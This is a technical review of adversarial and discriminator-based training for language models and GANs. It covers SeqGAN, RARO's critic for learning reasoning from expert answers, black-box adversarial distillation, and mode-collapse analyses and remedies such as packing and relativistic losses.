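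value of a word = [D(completion 1) + … + D(completion N)] / N

If four completions score 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the word is worth 0.25, and the generator shifts towards words that are worth more.

The motive was a weakness in ordinary language-model training, called maximum likelihood, which teaches a model to predict the next word of real text. In use, the model continues its own text, so early mistakes may compound, as they do in behavioural cloning. A generator that trains on its own sentences should not have this problem. Yu and colleagues reported large gains over maximum likelihood on artificial data, poems, speeches and music, and several similar methods followed.

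Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) argued in *Language GANs Falling Short* that the tests behind these gains were flawed. Most of them measured the quality of each sentence and ignored variety, so a generator could do well by repeating a few safe sentences. Lowering an ordinary model's temperature, a number that divides its internal word scores before they become probabilities, can make its output equally safe. For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two words from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. On one standard test, where lower scores are better, SeqGAN had scored 8.74 and the best of its successors 6.91. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 but 5.50 at 0.4.

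Caccia and colleagues then ran each model at a range of temperatures to compare quality at equal variety. The ordinary model matched or beat every adversarial one. They had tried 300 configurations of their own adversarial model and a sixth as many of the ordinary one, so the result isn't explained by a lack of tuning on the adversarial side. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) reached the same ranking with different measures. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes an adversarial model that narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it.

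This no longer applies, because both networks have changed. The early generators were small recurrent networks that had to learn the language from the training examples. A pretrained language model is fluent from the start, so the discriminator only has to steer it. The discriminator can be pretrained too, so it can work through an answer before judging it.

Pretraining alone was not enough, though. When Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 against a discriminator on a set of reading-comprehension answers, the model learned to write short answers but picked up little of the examples' content, and its text made less sense than the original GPT-2's.

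The other change was in reinforcement learning. The standard way to train a model to reason is now to have it write out its reasoning and an answer, then use a verifier that returns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct answers, so nobody has to tell the model how to reason. This works for mathematics and programming, but there is no such verifier for a poem or a financial analysis. There is a large supply of good finished work, but usually no record of the thinking behind it.

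### From expert answers to a reward

In *Escaping the Verifier* (first appeared November 2025), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov tried to get the same kind of learning from expert answers alone. They call their method RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization).

Fine-tuning normally raises the probability of the expert's answer a to a question q. For a model that reasons first, that probability is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning z:

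π(a|q) = sum over z of π(a, z|q)

Nobody can compute the sum because there are too many chains. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by looking for a reward that would lead a policy to give the expert's answers.

It starts from a known result. If a policy maximises a reward r(a, q) minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

π∗(a|q) = π₀(a|q) × exp(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q)

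where π₀ is the starting model and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose two answers are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 0.5, the better answer ends up e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other.

Each reward function therefore has its own best policy, and training can adjust the reward until that policy gives the expert answers a high probability. The direction of the adjustment is

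(1/β) × {[average slope of r over expert answers] − [average slope of r over π∗'s answers]}

where the slope is taken with respect to the reward function's parameters. The subtracted part comes from Z(q), which grows when r rises for answers the policy already favours. In words, the rule is to raise the reward for the expert's answers and lower it for the policy's, which is how a discriminator trains. Since π∗ is not available, the algorithm uses the current policy's answers instead.

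The last step is to define r as the probability that a language model, the critic, labels an answer "expert". Cai and colleagues prove that the rule above then amounts to reinforcement learning for the critic, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The critic and the policy can therefore train with the same algorithm. Cai and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several outputs for one question and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

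The derivation motivates the method well but describes it only loosely. The experiments set β to 0.001. At that value, π∗ would make an answer about 22,000 times as likely as an equally common answer whose reward was only 0.01 lower, and a policy in the middle of training is unlikely to be nearly that extreme. The critic Cai and colleagues ended up using also differs from the one in the proof.

### A critic that compares two answers

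A critic that sees one answer at a time becomes less able to distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's as the policy improves. Once the policy is as good as the expert, the critic does no better than chance, and the policy's rewards become random. Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic the expert's and the policy's answers to the same question together, and allow it to declare a tie.

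| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that is right with probability p gets an average reward of p for choosing an answer. Declaring a tie gives it 0.55, so it should choose only when p is above that. For poetry, Cai and colleagues set the critic's tie reward to 0.5, the average reward for guessing. The tie option helps the policy because it gets a steady reward of 0.6 when two answers are equally good, instead of a random 0 or 1. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time.

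The critic writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict, but it sees only the policy's final answer, not the policy's reasoning. On the mathematical tasks, the critic is prompted to pick the correct answer but rewarded for picking the expert's. The reward therefore uses an answer's source as a proxy for its correctness, which works as long as the expert is right. If the expert is wrong and the policy is right, the critic is rewarded for choosing the wrong answer.

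A single language model serves as both policy and critic, and each training batch contains examples for both roles. Half of the critic's examples come from a store of the policy's past answers, which keeps the critic from forgetting them. On the same hardware, each training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier. The method also needed more steps, because the critic has to be trained before its feedback can improve the policy.

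### Results on arithmetic, mathematics and poetry

The simplest test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the expert answers, and Cai and colleagues dropped any puzzle it could not solve. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 2.0% of the test puzzles before training, 40.7% after fine-tuning on the expert answers, 54.4% after training with the critic and 57.7% after training with a verifier.

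The gain over fine-tuning depended on how many tokens the model could use to reason. The fine-tuned model solved 40.7% of puzzles at every limit. The model trained with the critic solved only 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, but 61.3% with 4,096. Training with the critic had taught it to search by trying combinations and discarding those that failed.

One published example shows 19 failed attempts before the model reaches the target of 24 with 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). During those attempts, it calls 50 "too low" and tries one combination three times. The critic receives only the final expression, so it does not penalise sloppy reasoning that leads to a correct answer. The same is true of a verifier that checks only the answer.

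The second test was DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 general mathematics problems, with 635 held back for testing. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
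| 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

On Countdown, the critic recovered 52.4 points of the verifier's 55.7-point improvement, or 94%. On DeepMath, it recovered between 55% and 60% at all three sizes. This is probably because checking a Countdown answer takes only arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem, which a critic based on the same small model as the policy often cannot do.

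The third test, poetry, had no verifier. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, had GPT-5 write a prompt to match each one, and used the original poem as the expert answer. GPT-5 also judged the poems that the trained models wrote for 256 held-out prompts. It scored each poem, with the scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and separately compared each one with the original.

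| Model size (parameters) | Score, fine-tuning | Score, RARO | Wins against the original, fine-tuning | Wins against the original, RARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 53.7 | 67.8 | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 57.4 | 71.9 | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| 7 billion | 65.4 | 77.3 | 5.9% | 25.0% |

### How much of the verifier is really missing?

During training, RARO's critic always sees an expert answer alongside the model's answer to the same question. RARO therefore does without a checking procedure but still needs an expert answer for every question, whereas the skeleton discriminator needed only a collection of unmatched valid poses. In mathematics, a known answer provides most of what a verifier needs, since a simple program can often compare the model's answer with it. The critic's task is still harder than the program's, because it isn't told which of the two answers to trust.

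Testing the method on tasks that have a verifier, but withholding it during training, is sensible because the verifier can then measure how well the training worked. But the method is meant for tasks like poetry, where the evidence is weakest. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged the poems, and Cai and colleagues report no human ratings. The critic is also a language model, prompted to act as a professor of creative writing, so the policy may partly have learned to write poems that language models rate highly. The real poems in the training pairs should counteract this, but human readers would be needed to judge how well.

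The critic's reasoning about poems also seems unreliable. In a published example, the 7-billion-parameter model praised the second of two poems for imagery that relates directly to the Titanic, then wrote that this poem doesn't explicitly use the tragedy, and finally chose it as the winner.

Training on poetry was also unsteady. The rewards of both roles and the policy's score on validation prompts fluctuated, although the overall trend was upward. Cai and colleagues tested the version of each model that had done best in validation. This is normal practice, but it requires a trusted measure of quality to decide when to stop. For the mathematical tasks, that was presumably the verifier. On a task with no verifier, the method would need a judge for this purpose, even if the judge played no part in training.

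The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and trained with at most 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Cai and colleagues chose models that had not been trained to reason, so that any reasoning would come from the method. They leave larger models, and models that already reason well, to future work. Size did not always help, since on Countdown the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one with both the critic (49.7%) and the verifier (53.5%). Cai and colleagues have no definite explanation for this.

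They also removed each part of the method in turn and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath.

| Version | DeepMath accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 |
| No tie option | 38.6 |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9 |
| No store of past answers | 35.4 |

The table doesn't fully support Cai and colleagues' conclusion that every part is essential. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two figures has a standard deviation of roughly 2.7. The losses from using separate models and from removing the tie could easily be noise. The standard deviations also leave out variation between training runs, because they come from resampling the test problems.

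The case for written reasoning is stronger, because the drop without it has a visible mechanism. The critic ended up outputting a tie every time, so all the policy's answers earned the same reward, and identical rewards provide no learning signal for GRPO.

### When the expert is another model

The reference examples can also come from a stronger language model. Training a small "student" model on a larger "teacher" is called distillation, and it works best when the training data includes the probability the teacher gives to each word. Companies that sell access to their models often return only the text, in which case developers usually fine-tune the student on that text alone.

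Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, added a discriminator to this set-up and called the result generative adversarial distillation. The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a prompt x and a response y a single score, D(x, y). Its loss is

−log σ(D(x, teacher's response) − D(x, student's response))

where σ is the logistic function. If the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's scores 0, the loss is 0.13. If both score the same, it is 0.69. This is the loss of a preference-trained reward model, except that the teacher's response always counts as the preferred one. The student's reward is simply the score of its own response, and GRPO compares eight responses to each prompt.

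Unlike RARO's critic, this discriminator writes no reasoning and scores each response separately. It receives the teacher's response only when it is being updated. It works even though RARO's critic collapsed without reasoning, but the tasks are different. Recognising GPT-5's style in a chat response probably takes much less thought than finding the error in an integral.

Chi and colleagues collected responses from the teacher model, GPT-5-Chat, to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned each student on these responses for one pass through the data while training the discriminator to tell the student's responses from the teacher's. They then ran two passes of adversarial training. To evaluate each student, they had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each of 500 test prompts and score the student's response against it. The teacher scored 51.7 on this test, and its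 responses averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Score before training | Score, fine-tuning | Score, with discriminator | Tokens per response, fine-tuning | Tokens per response, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
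| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

The discriminator helped every student, and it also helped on three sets of prompts from other sources, where plain fine-tuning sometimes made a student worse. The fine-tuned student shared more short phrases with the teacher yet scored lower, which suggests that it copied wording more than substance. Human annotators compared responses from three of the students and preferred the adversarially trained version more than half the time in almost every comparison.

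The largest student scored slightly higher than its teacher, which is a reason for caution. Its responses were a third longer than the teacher's, and this may have raised its score because GPT-4o's instructions included rating "level of detail". All five students' responses grew longer on this test set, although Chi and colleagues write that their method preserves a student's original response length. A discriminator can easily detect differences in length, so a gap this large suggests that the students did not yet imitate the teacher closely. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to help choose which version of each model to report. The human comparisons make it unlikely that the whole gain is an artefact, although people may also favour longer responses.

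The student and discriminator had to be evenly matched. Without its preliminary training, the discriminator gave the 7-billion-parameter student no benefit over fine-tuning (49.0 against 49.2). Replacing the 3-billion-parameter student's discriminator with one of 7 billion lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. A loss that classified responses one at a time, as in the 2014 game, gave 47.9. This fits with RARO's finding that comparing two answers works better than judging one, though the tasks and discriminators differ greatly. When the discriminator was frozen before the student's reinforcement learning, it failed within a few hundred steps.

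Distillation makes reference examples easy to get, since a teacher can answer any prompt, but it doesn't provide a way to verify the answers. A discriminator trained with GPT-5 as the teacher rewards responses that resemble GPT-5's, including any mistakes GPT-5 tends to make.

### Learning from expert answers without a discriminator

A model can also learn reasoning from expert answers without a critic. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a chain of reasoning for making the reference answer easier to predict. The policy reads a question and writes its reasoning. The algorithm then appends the reference answer and records the probability the policy gives to each answer token. It combines these probabilities into one score, subtracts the score the policy would get without reasoning, and sets negative results to zero.

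How the probabilities are combined matters a great deal. Suppose a reference answer has nine tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one difficult token with a probability of 0.05, and good reasoning raises the difficult one to 0.5. The ordinary average rises only from 0.90 to 0.94, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) rises from 0.73 to 0.92. When Wang and colleagues reran RLPR, an earlier method that used the ordinary average, the model's reasoning shrank to short, repetitive text, probably because easy tokens made up most of the reward and needed no reasoning. Their best version on the Llama models weights each token by −log of the probability the model gives it without reasoning, so the difficult token in this example gets about 300 times the weight of an easy one.

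Wang and colleagues trained three models on 200,000 questions and answers and tested them on nine benchmarks. For the largest, Llama-3.1-8B, the reported overall score was 46.0 after fine-tuning, 50.8 with RLPR and 56.2 with the best new version. (A plain average of the nine published scores gives 43.3, 48.8 and 54.5, so the ranking is the same.) On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three scores were 29.0, 65.0 and 76.0. On the smallest model, the new version scored higher overall than fine-tuning, while RLPR and two other earlier methods scored lower. Wang and colleagues ran all the earlier methods themselves, so the comparison depends on how well they reproduced them.

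Cai and colleagues had already compared RARO with a simpler reward of this kind. On DeepMath it was the strongest alternative to RARO, reaching 49.3% at the largest size against RARO's 57.5%. On Countdown it solved only 2.2% of puzzles, barely more than the untrained model. They suspect that the small starting model could not produce reasoning good enough to learn from. On poetry the simpler reward did worse than fine-tuning at every size.

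Another likely reason is that these tasks have many good answers. If the reference answer is 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) and the policy's reasoning leads to 48 / ((19 − 11) − 6), the policy has solved the puzzle, but it may give the reference expression a low probability and so receive a low reward. A critic that checks both expressions can declare a tie. The problem is worse for poems, because no reasoning about a prompt could make one particular poem predictable.

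Cai and colleagues also tried two methods that need neither a critic nor a probability reward. In the first, they had the model write an explanation for each expert answer, then fine-tuned it on the explanations and answers. This reached 48.6% on DeepMath at the largest size but only 12.5% on Countdown. The second was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They always marked the expert's answer as the preferred one. After this training, the largest model scored 36.9% on DeepMath, down from 44.2%.

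These results don't show whether a critic is better than a well-designed probability reward, because Cai and colleagues did not test the weighted version and the two papers use different models and data. For questions with one short correct answer, the probability reward is simpler because it doesn't require training a second role and keeping the two in balance. A critic has a clearer advantage when good answers can differ widely from the expert's.

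## Why does the generator lose variety, and can the discriminator notice?

A generator can produce convincing outputs but too few kinds of them to match the variety of the reference examples. This is called mode collapse, after the modes, or peaks, of a distribution. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) defines it in a way that works for any kind of output. A generator shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of outputs makes up at least δ of the reference examples but at most ε of the generated ones. In the three-pose example, crouching makes up a tenth of the reference examples and the generator never produces it, so δ = 0.1 and ε = 0. Collapse is worse when δ is large and ε is small.

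Mode collapse is different from overfitting. An overfitted generator sticks too closely to its training examples, but it may still reproduce every kind of example in the training set. A collapsed generator produces only a few different images, though these may resemble nothing in the training set.

Mode collapse is also different from model collapse, in which models degrade because they train on the outputs of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in 2024. They trained a language model on its own output for nine generations, and it responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits. Mode collapse doesn't require generated training data and can happen within a single training run.

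### Chasing the highest score

Suppose the discriminator is frozen. If the generator produces output y with frequency q(y), its average score is

sum over y of q(y) × D(y)

The generator's average score is a weighted average of the scores of its outputs, so it can't exceed the highest score. It equals the highest score only if the generator puts all its probability on outputs that have that score. The same holds if the generator maximises the average of log D. The best generator against a frozen discriminator therefore has no variety, unless several outputs tie for the highest score.

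In the three-pose example, crouching had the highest score. Suppose that the generator can now find that pose, and that the two networks take turns moving all the way to their best responses. The generator switches entirely to crouching. The retrained discriminator then scores crouching at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, and the two poses the generator no longer produces at 1. The table shows two more rounds, in which the generator chooses one pose whenever two tie for the highest score.

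| Generator's output | New score, striding | New score, standing | New score, crouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% striding, 10% standing | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Crouching only | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Striding only | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| Standing only | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |

This can go on forever. In every round, the discriminator's scores are exactly right for the generator it was just trained against, yet the generator is still collapsed in every round after the first. There is a solution in which the generator matches the reference frequencies and every pose scores one half, but the two networks keep overshooting it.

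Real training takes small steps instead of jumping, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the networks settle. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example in which one player adjusts x to make xy small while the other adjusts y to make xy large. The solution is x = y = 0, but gradient descent circles around it. Some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, have no solution in which each player keeps to one strategy. Training the discriminator on stored outputs as well as new ones, as Cai and colleagues did, makes it harder for the generator to return to a pose it has stopped producing.

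### Judging several outputs together

A discriminator that looks at one output at a time gives identical outputs the same score and passes the same gradient back to each. According to Salimans and colleagues, this is why a collapsed generator has trouble recovering. The discriminator learns that the repeated output is generated and pushes it elsewhere, but all the copies move together because no part of the gradient separates them.

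Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator information about the rest of the batch. For each pair of outputs i and j, the discriminator computes a closeness

c(i, j) = exp(−distance between i and j)

where the distance uses features that the discriminator learns. It then adds up each output's closeness to the others. In a batch of 64, an output identical to the other 63 gets a total of 63. If the others are all at a distance of 5, the total is only 63 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.42. Batches of reference examples never have totals near 63, so a repetitive batch is easy to recognise. The full method computes several such totals for each output, and the discriminator still gives each output its own score.

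Salimans and colleagues reported that people could tell the resulting handwritten digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is evidence that the digits looked real, but it doesn't measure how varied they were. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) describes a simpler version of the method, from a later image generator called Progressive GAN, that uses the standard deviation of each feature across the batch.

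Lin and colleagues proposed an even simpler method, called packing. The discriminator receives m outputs at once, either all genuine or all generated, and gives them a single score. This requires enlarging only the discriminator's input layer.

They explain why this works with an example in which the reference examples are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator never produces a number below 0.2 and spreads its outputs evenly over the rest. Another covers the whole range but produces numbers below 0.5 only 30% of the time. Both are at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the reference examples, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. A discriminator that sees one number at a time can do no better than 60% accuracy against either generator, so it doesn't penalise the one with the gap more heavily. Packing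 shows the discriminator several numbers at once, which makes the generator with the gap easier to detect than the other.

| Numbers per pack | Distance, generator with a gap | Distance, uneven generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A pack of four genuine numbers has a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance of including at least one number below 0.2, which the generator with the gap never produces. Lin and colleagues prove that if two distributions are at distance τ, the distance between packs of m samples drawn from them is at most 1 − (1 − τ)^m. The generator with the gap reaches this limit. The proof assumes an ideal discriminator, unlimited data and a simpler loss than the one in the 2014 game.

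The packing experiment used a dataset with 1,000 known kinds of image, each made by stacking three handwritten digits as the colour channels of one picture. A separate classifier read the digits in each generated image to count how many kinds the generator produced. The table gives the average count.

| Networks | No packing | Packs of 2 | Packs of 3 | Packs of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard image GAN | 79 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
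| Discriminator half the generator's size | 488 | 841 | 867 | 820 |
| Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 79 | 485 | 601 | 667 |
| Small networks with a Wasserstein critic | 314 | 928 | 949 | 966 |

Packing adds very few parameters, so these large gains don't come from a bigger discriminator. Minibatch discrimination was less reliable. It produced 837 kinds in the second row's setting but only 25 in the first row's, where the unmodified network produced 79. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other GANs may also find most or all of the kinds if tuned properly.

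### What a small discriminator misses

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that even a perfectly trained discriminator can miss a generator's lack of variety if the discriminator is of limited size. The argument concerns the generator's support, which is the set of outputs it can produce.

Suppose a generator has memorised m genuine outputs, drawn at random, and produces nothing else. For any one discriminator, the average score over those m outputs is probably close to the average over all genuine outputs, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is probably close to the whole electorate. The chance that the two averages differ by more than ε shrinks roughly as exp(−mε²). A discriminator with p parameters can behave in only a limited number of meaningfully different ways, and the logarithm of that number grows roughly in proportion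 to p. So once mε² is somewhat larger than p, probably no discriminator of that size can separate the memorised outputs from the full distribution by more than ε in average score.

The exact condition is

m ≥ c × p × Δ² × log(L × L_φ × p/ε) / ε²

where c is a constant, Δ limits the size of the terms in the discriminator's objective, L limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its parameters, and L_φ limits how fast the objective changes with that output. Apart from the constants and the logarithm, a support of about p/ε² outputs is enough. Giving the discriminator more reference examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

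The theorem shows that a discriminator can miss collapse, but not that collapse will happen. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, far more than the number of images in most training sets of the time. A generator with that much variety would be good enough for many purposes. A smaller support might also go undetected, but the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller.

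The same result also shows that if the generator does well against every discriminator of a given size on the training examples, it will also do well on new examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this guarantee covers only the game between the generator and the discriminator. The discriminator must also be able to represent the features that matter.

### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for this problem in trained generators. Nobody can list every image a generator might produce, so they estimated the number from repetitions. The idea is the same as in the birthday paradox, where a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one repetition among M samples is approximately

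1 − exp(−M²/2N)

Setting this to one half gives N = M²/(2 log 2), or about 0.72 × M².

Exact duplicates almost never occur in generated images, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and people decided whether any pair showed essentially the same image. A standard image GAN trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced a duplicate in at least half of its batches of about 400 faces. The formula gives a support of 0.72 × 400² ≈ 115,000 faces. Arora and Zhang use the rougher estimate M², which gives 160,000. Both figures are smaller than the training set and tiny compared with the variety of human faces.

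The generator wasn't simply copying its training data, because the duplicated faces differed from the most similar training photographs found. With another design, which also trains a network to map images back to noise, duplicates appeared in batches of about 1,000, suggesting that it could produce up to a million distinct images. On a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, duplicates from the best generator appeared in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, but it took batches of 500 for birds and ships.

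One weakness of the test is that, with a batch of 20, it would fail a generator that produces one image 10% of the time but is otherwise extremely varied. Arora and Zhang reasonably reply that such repetition would also be a fault. A more practical limit is that the images must be sharp enough for people to compare, so the test didn't work on the blurry faces from variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator that trains without a discriminator.

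Arora and colleagues had suggested training a mixture of several generators and discriminators, and judged by eye that its faces were more varied. But the birthday test found duplicates in batches of about 400 of the mixture's faces, the same as for a single generator.

The theorem suggests that a larger discriminator should force more variety. Arora and Zhang found that the estimated support grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, though they call this a crude first test. Lin and colleagues' results were less consistent. As they enlarged the discriminator, the chance of a duplicate in a batch of 1,024 faces went from 100% to 42%, 86% and then 65%. With packs of two, the corresponding figures were 33%, 0%, 0% and 17%. They used only 20 batches per setting, but packing clearly helped more than size did.

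### Comparing real and generated outputs in pairs

Another remedy, from *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018), is to train the discriminator to estimate whether a genuine output is more realistic than a randomly chosen generated one. Chi and colleagues later used the same discriminator loss for distillation, with the teacher's response in place of the genuine output and the student's in place of the generated one. In the 2018 method the generator is trained to raise this loss, whereas the student in distillation was rewarded only for its own score.

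Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, explain why pairing should protect variety. In the original game, a single boundary may separate all the genuine outputs from all the generated ones, so the generator can succeed by moving everything just across the nearest point of that boundary. In the paired game, the discriminator compares each generated output with genuine ones of every kind. This in effect creates a boundary near each genuine output, so crossing at one point is no longer enough. They cite Sun and colleagues, who proved that the original game has exponentially many bad solutions where training can get stuck, and that the paired game has no such solutions that drop modes.

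Training can still fail to reach a good solution, however. Huang and colleagues prove that the paired game doesn't always converge by itself, so they add two penalties:

R₁ = (γ/2) × average squared slope of D at genuine outputs

R₂ = (γ/2) × average squared slope of D at generated outputs

Here the slope is how fast D changes as the output changes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the generator matches the reference examples, D should be flat so that it doesn't push the generator away again. Peng and colleagues penalised the slope at real motions for the same reason. Gulrajani and colleagues' penalty for the Wasserstein critic pulls the slope towards 1 instead, so the critic keeps pushing the generator even when it matches the examples.

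With either penalty, the paired game provably converges if it starts close enough to the solution. In practice it starts farther away, and when Huang and colleagues tried the losses on the stacked digits, training needed both penalties.

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds produced (of 1,000) | KL divergence from equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R₁ only | Training failed | – |
| Paired | R₁ only | Training failed | – |
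| Original | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.93 |
| Paired | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.08 |

The last two rows provide the best evidence for pairing, because they differ only in the loss. Giving the discriminator the standard deviation across the batch raised Progressive GAN's count only from 857 to 881. Huang and colleagues' full system, R3GAN, uses modern network designs and reduced the divergence further, to 0.029.

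A generator can produce all 1,000 kinds and still lack variety within each kind, and real photographs have no agreed list of kinds to count. Huang and colleagues therefore measured recall, roughly the share of genuine images that fall within the range of what the generator produces. On small photographs in ten categories, R3GAN had a recall of 0.57. StyleGAN-XL, a competing GAN, had 0.47, although it did slightly better on the standard measure of image quality. On ImageNet photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, an older GAN, and about 0.63 for many diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and don't need a discriminator.

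So GANs no longer have to lose most of their variety, at least on images of this size. Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used it to generate embryo images.

### Loss of variety in language models

Language models lose variety when they train on a reward, even without a discriminator. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human preferences made models generalise better to unfamiliar prompts than fine-tuning did, but significantly reduced the variety of their answers. In 2025, Murthy and colleagues treated a model's answers as if they came from a population of people. Models with preference training had less varied concepts than models without it, and no model's concepts were as varied as people's.

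Verifiers don't prevent this loss of variety either. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that models trained with a verifier produce less varied solutions than the models they started from. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising expected reward alone, which concentrates a policy on a few high-scoring answers even when others are about as good. As with a frozen discriminator, variety doesn't increase the reward. A verifier gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so a policy that always uses one correct method gets the same reward as one that uses five.

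The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to its starting model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that variety keeps falling without the penalty and that the penalty preserves some of it. The penalty also lowers training accuracy, because it discourages correct steps to which the starting model gave low probability. The trade-off between variety and accuracy is therefore better when the starting model is already capable.

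*ProteinZero* (2025), which trains a model to design proteins, proves that a policy with a KL penalty can't collapse onto exactly one output. If all the probability were on one output, moving a tiny amount ε to another would reduce the penalty by roughly −ε log ε, but would reduce the reward only in proportion to ε. Per unit of probability moved, the penalty therefore falls by roughly −log ε, which is about 7 when ε is 0.001 and 14 when it is a millionth. As ε shrinks, this eventually exceeds any fixed loss of reward per unit. But with a weak penalty, the policy may still give the alternatives so little probability that nobody ever sees them.

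The direction of the penalty also affects how strongly it discourages lost variety. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), averages over the policy's outputs, while the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the starting model's outputs. Suppose the starting model uses five styles equally often and the policy drops four of them. The reverse KL is log 5, or about 1.6, so with β = 0.05 the collapse lowers the reward by only 0.08. The forward KL is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to some outputs the starting model produces.

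*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tested nearly this case by building a model that wrote solutions to database problems in five styles, training it by reinforcement learning, and counting the styles in 32 answers to each question. Most of the answers ended up in one style with the reverse KL, but the model kept much more of its range of styles with the forward KL. The demonstration is clean, although the styles were artificial and easy to count.

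An adversarial reward could counter the loss of variety, because a discriminator trained alongside the policy lowers the score of whatever the policy overproduces. Suppose the reference answers use five styles equally, while the policy uses one of them 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. An ideal discriminator scores the common style at 0.2/1.16, or about 0.17, and each rare style at 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95, whereas a verifier would give all five the same reward.

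This may not work in practice for three reasons. First, the policy can only learn from answers it writes. In this example, a group of eight answers has a 72% chance of containing only the common style, and under GRPO the policy would then learn nothing about style from the discriminator's preference. Second, the reference data may have too few answers to each question. Cai and colleagues had one expert answer per question, which can't show the discriminator how much good answers to the same question should vary. Third, if the discriminator falls behind the policy, its reward behaves like a frozen discriminator's and encourages collapse.

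Early adversarial text generators never beat ordinary models at equal variety. That is also a warning, though a weak one because their networks were so much smaller than today's. Few direct tests have been done on modern language models, but the discussion of incomplete verifiers below describes one on short stories. For now, it seems unsafe to assume, without measuring variety, that an adversarial reward will preserve it.

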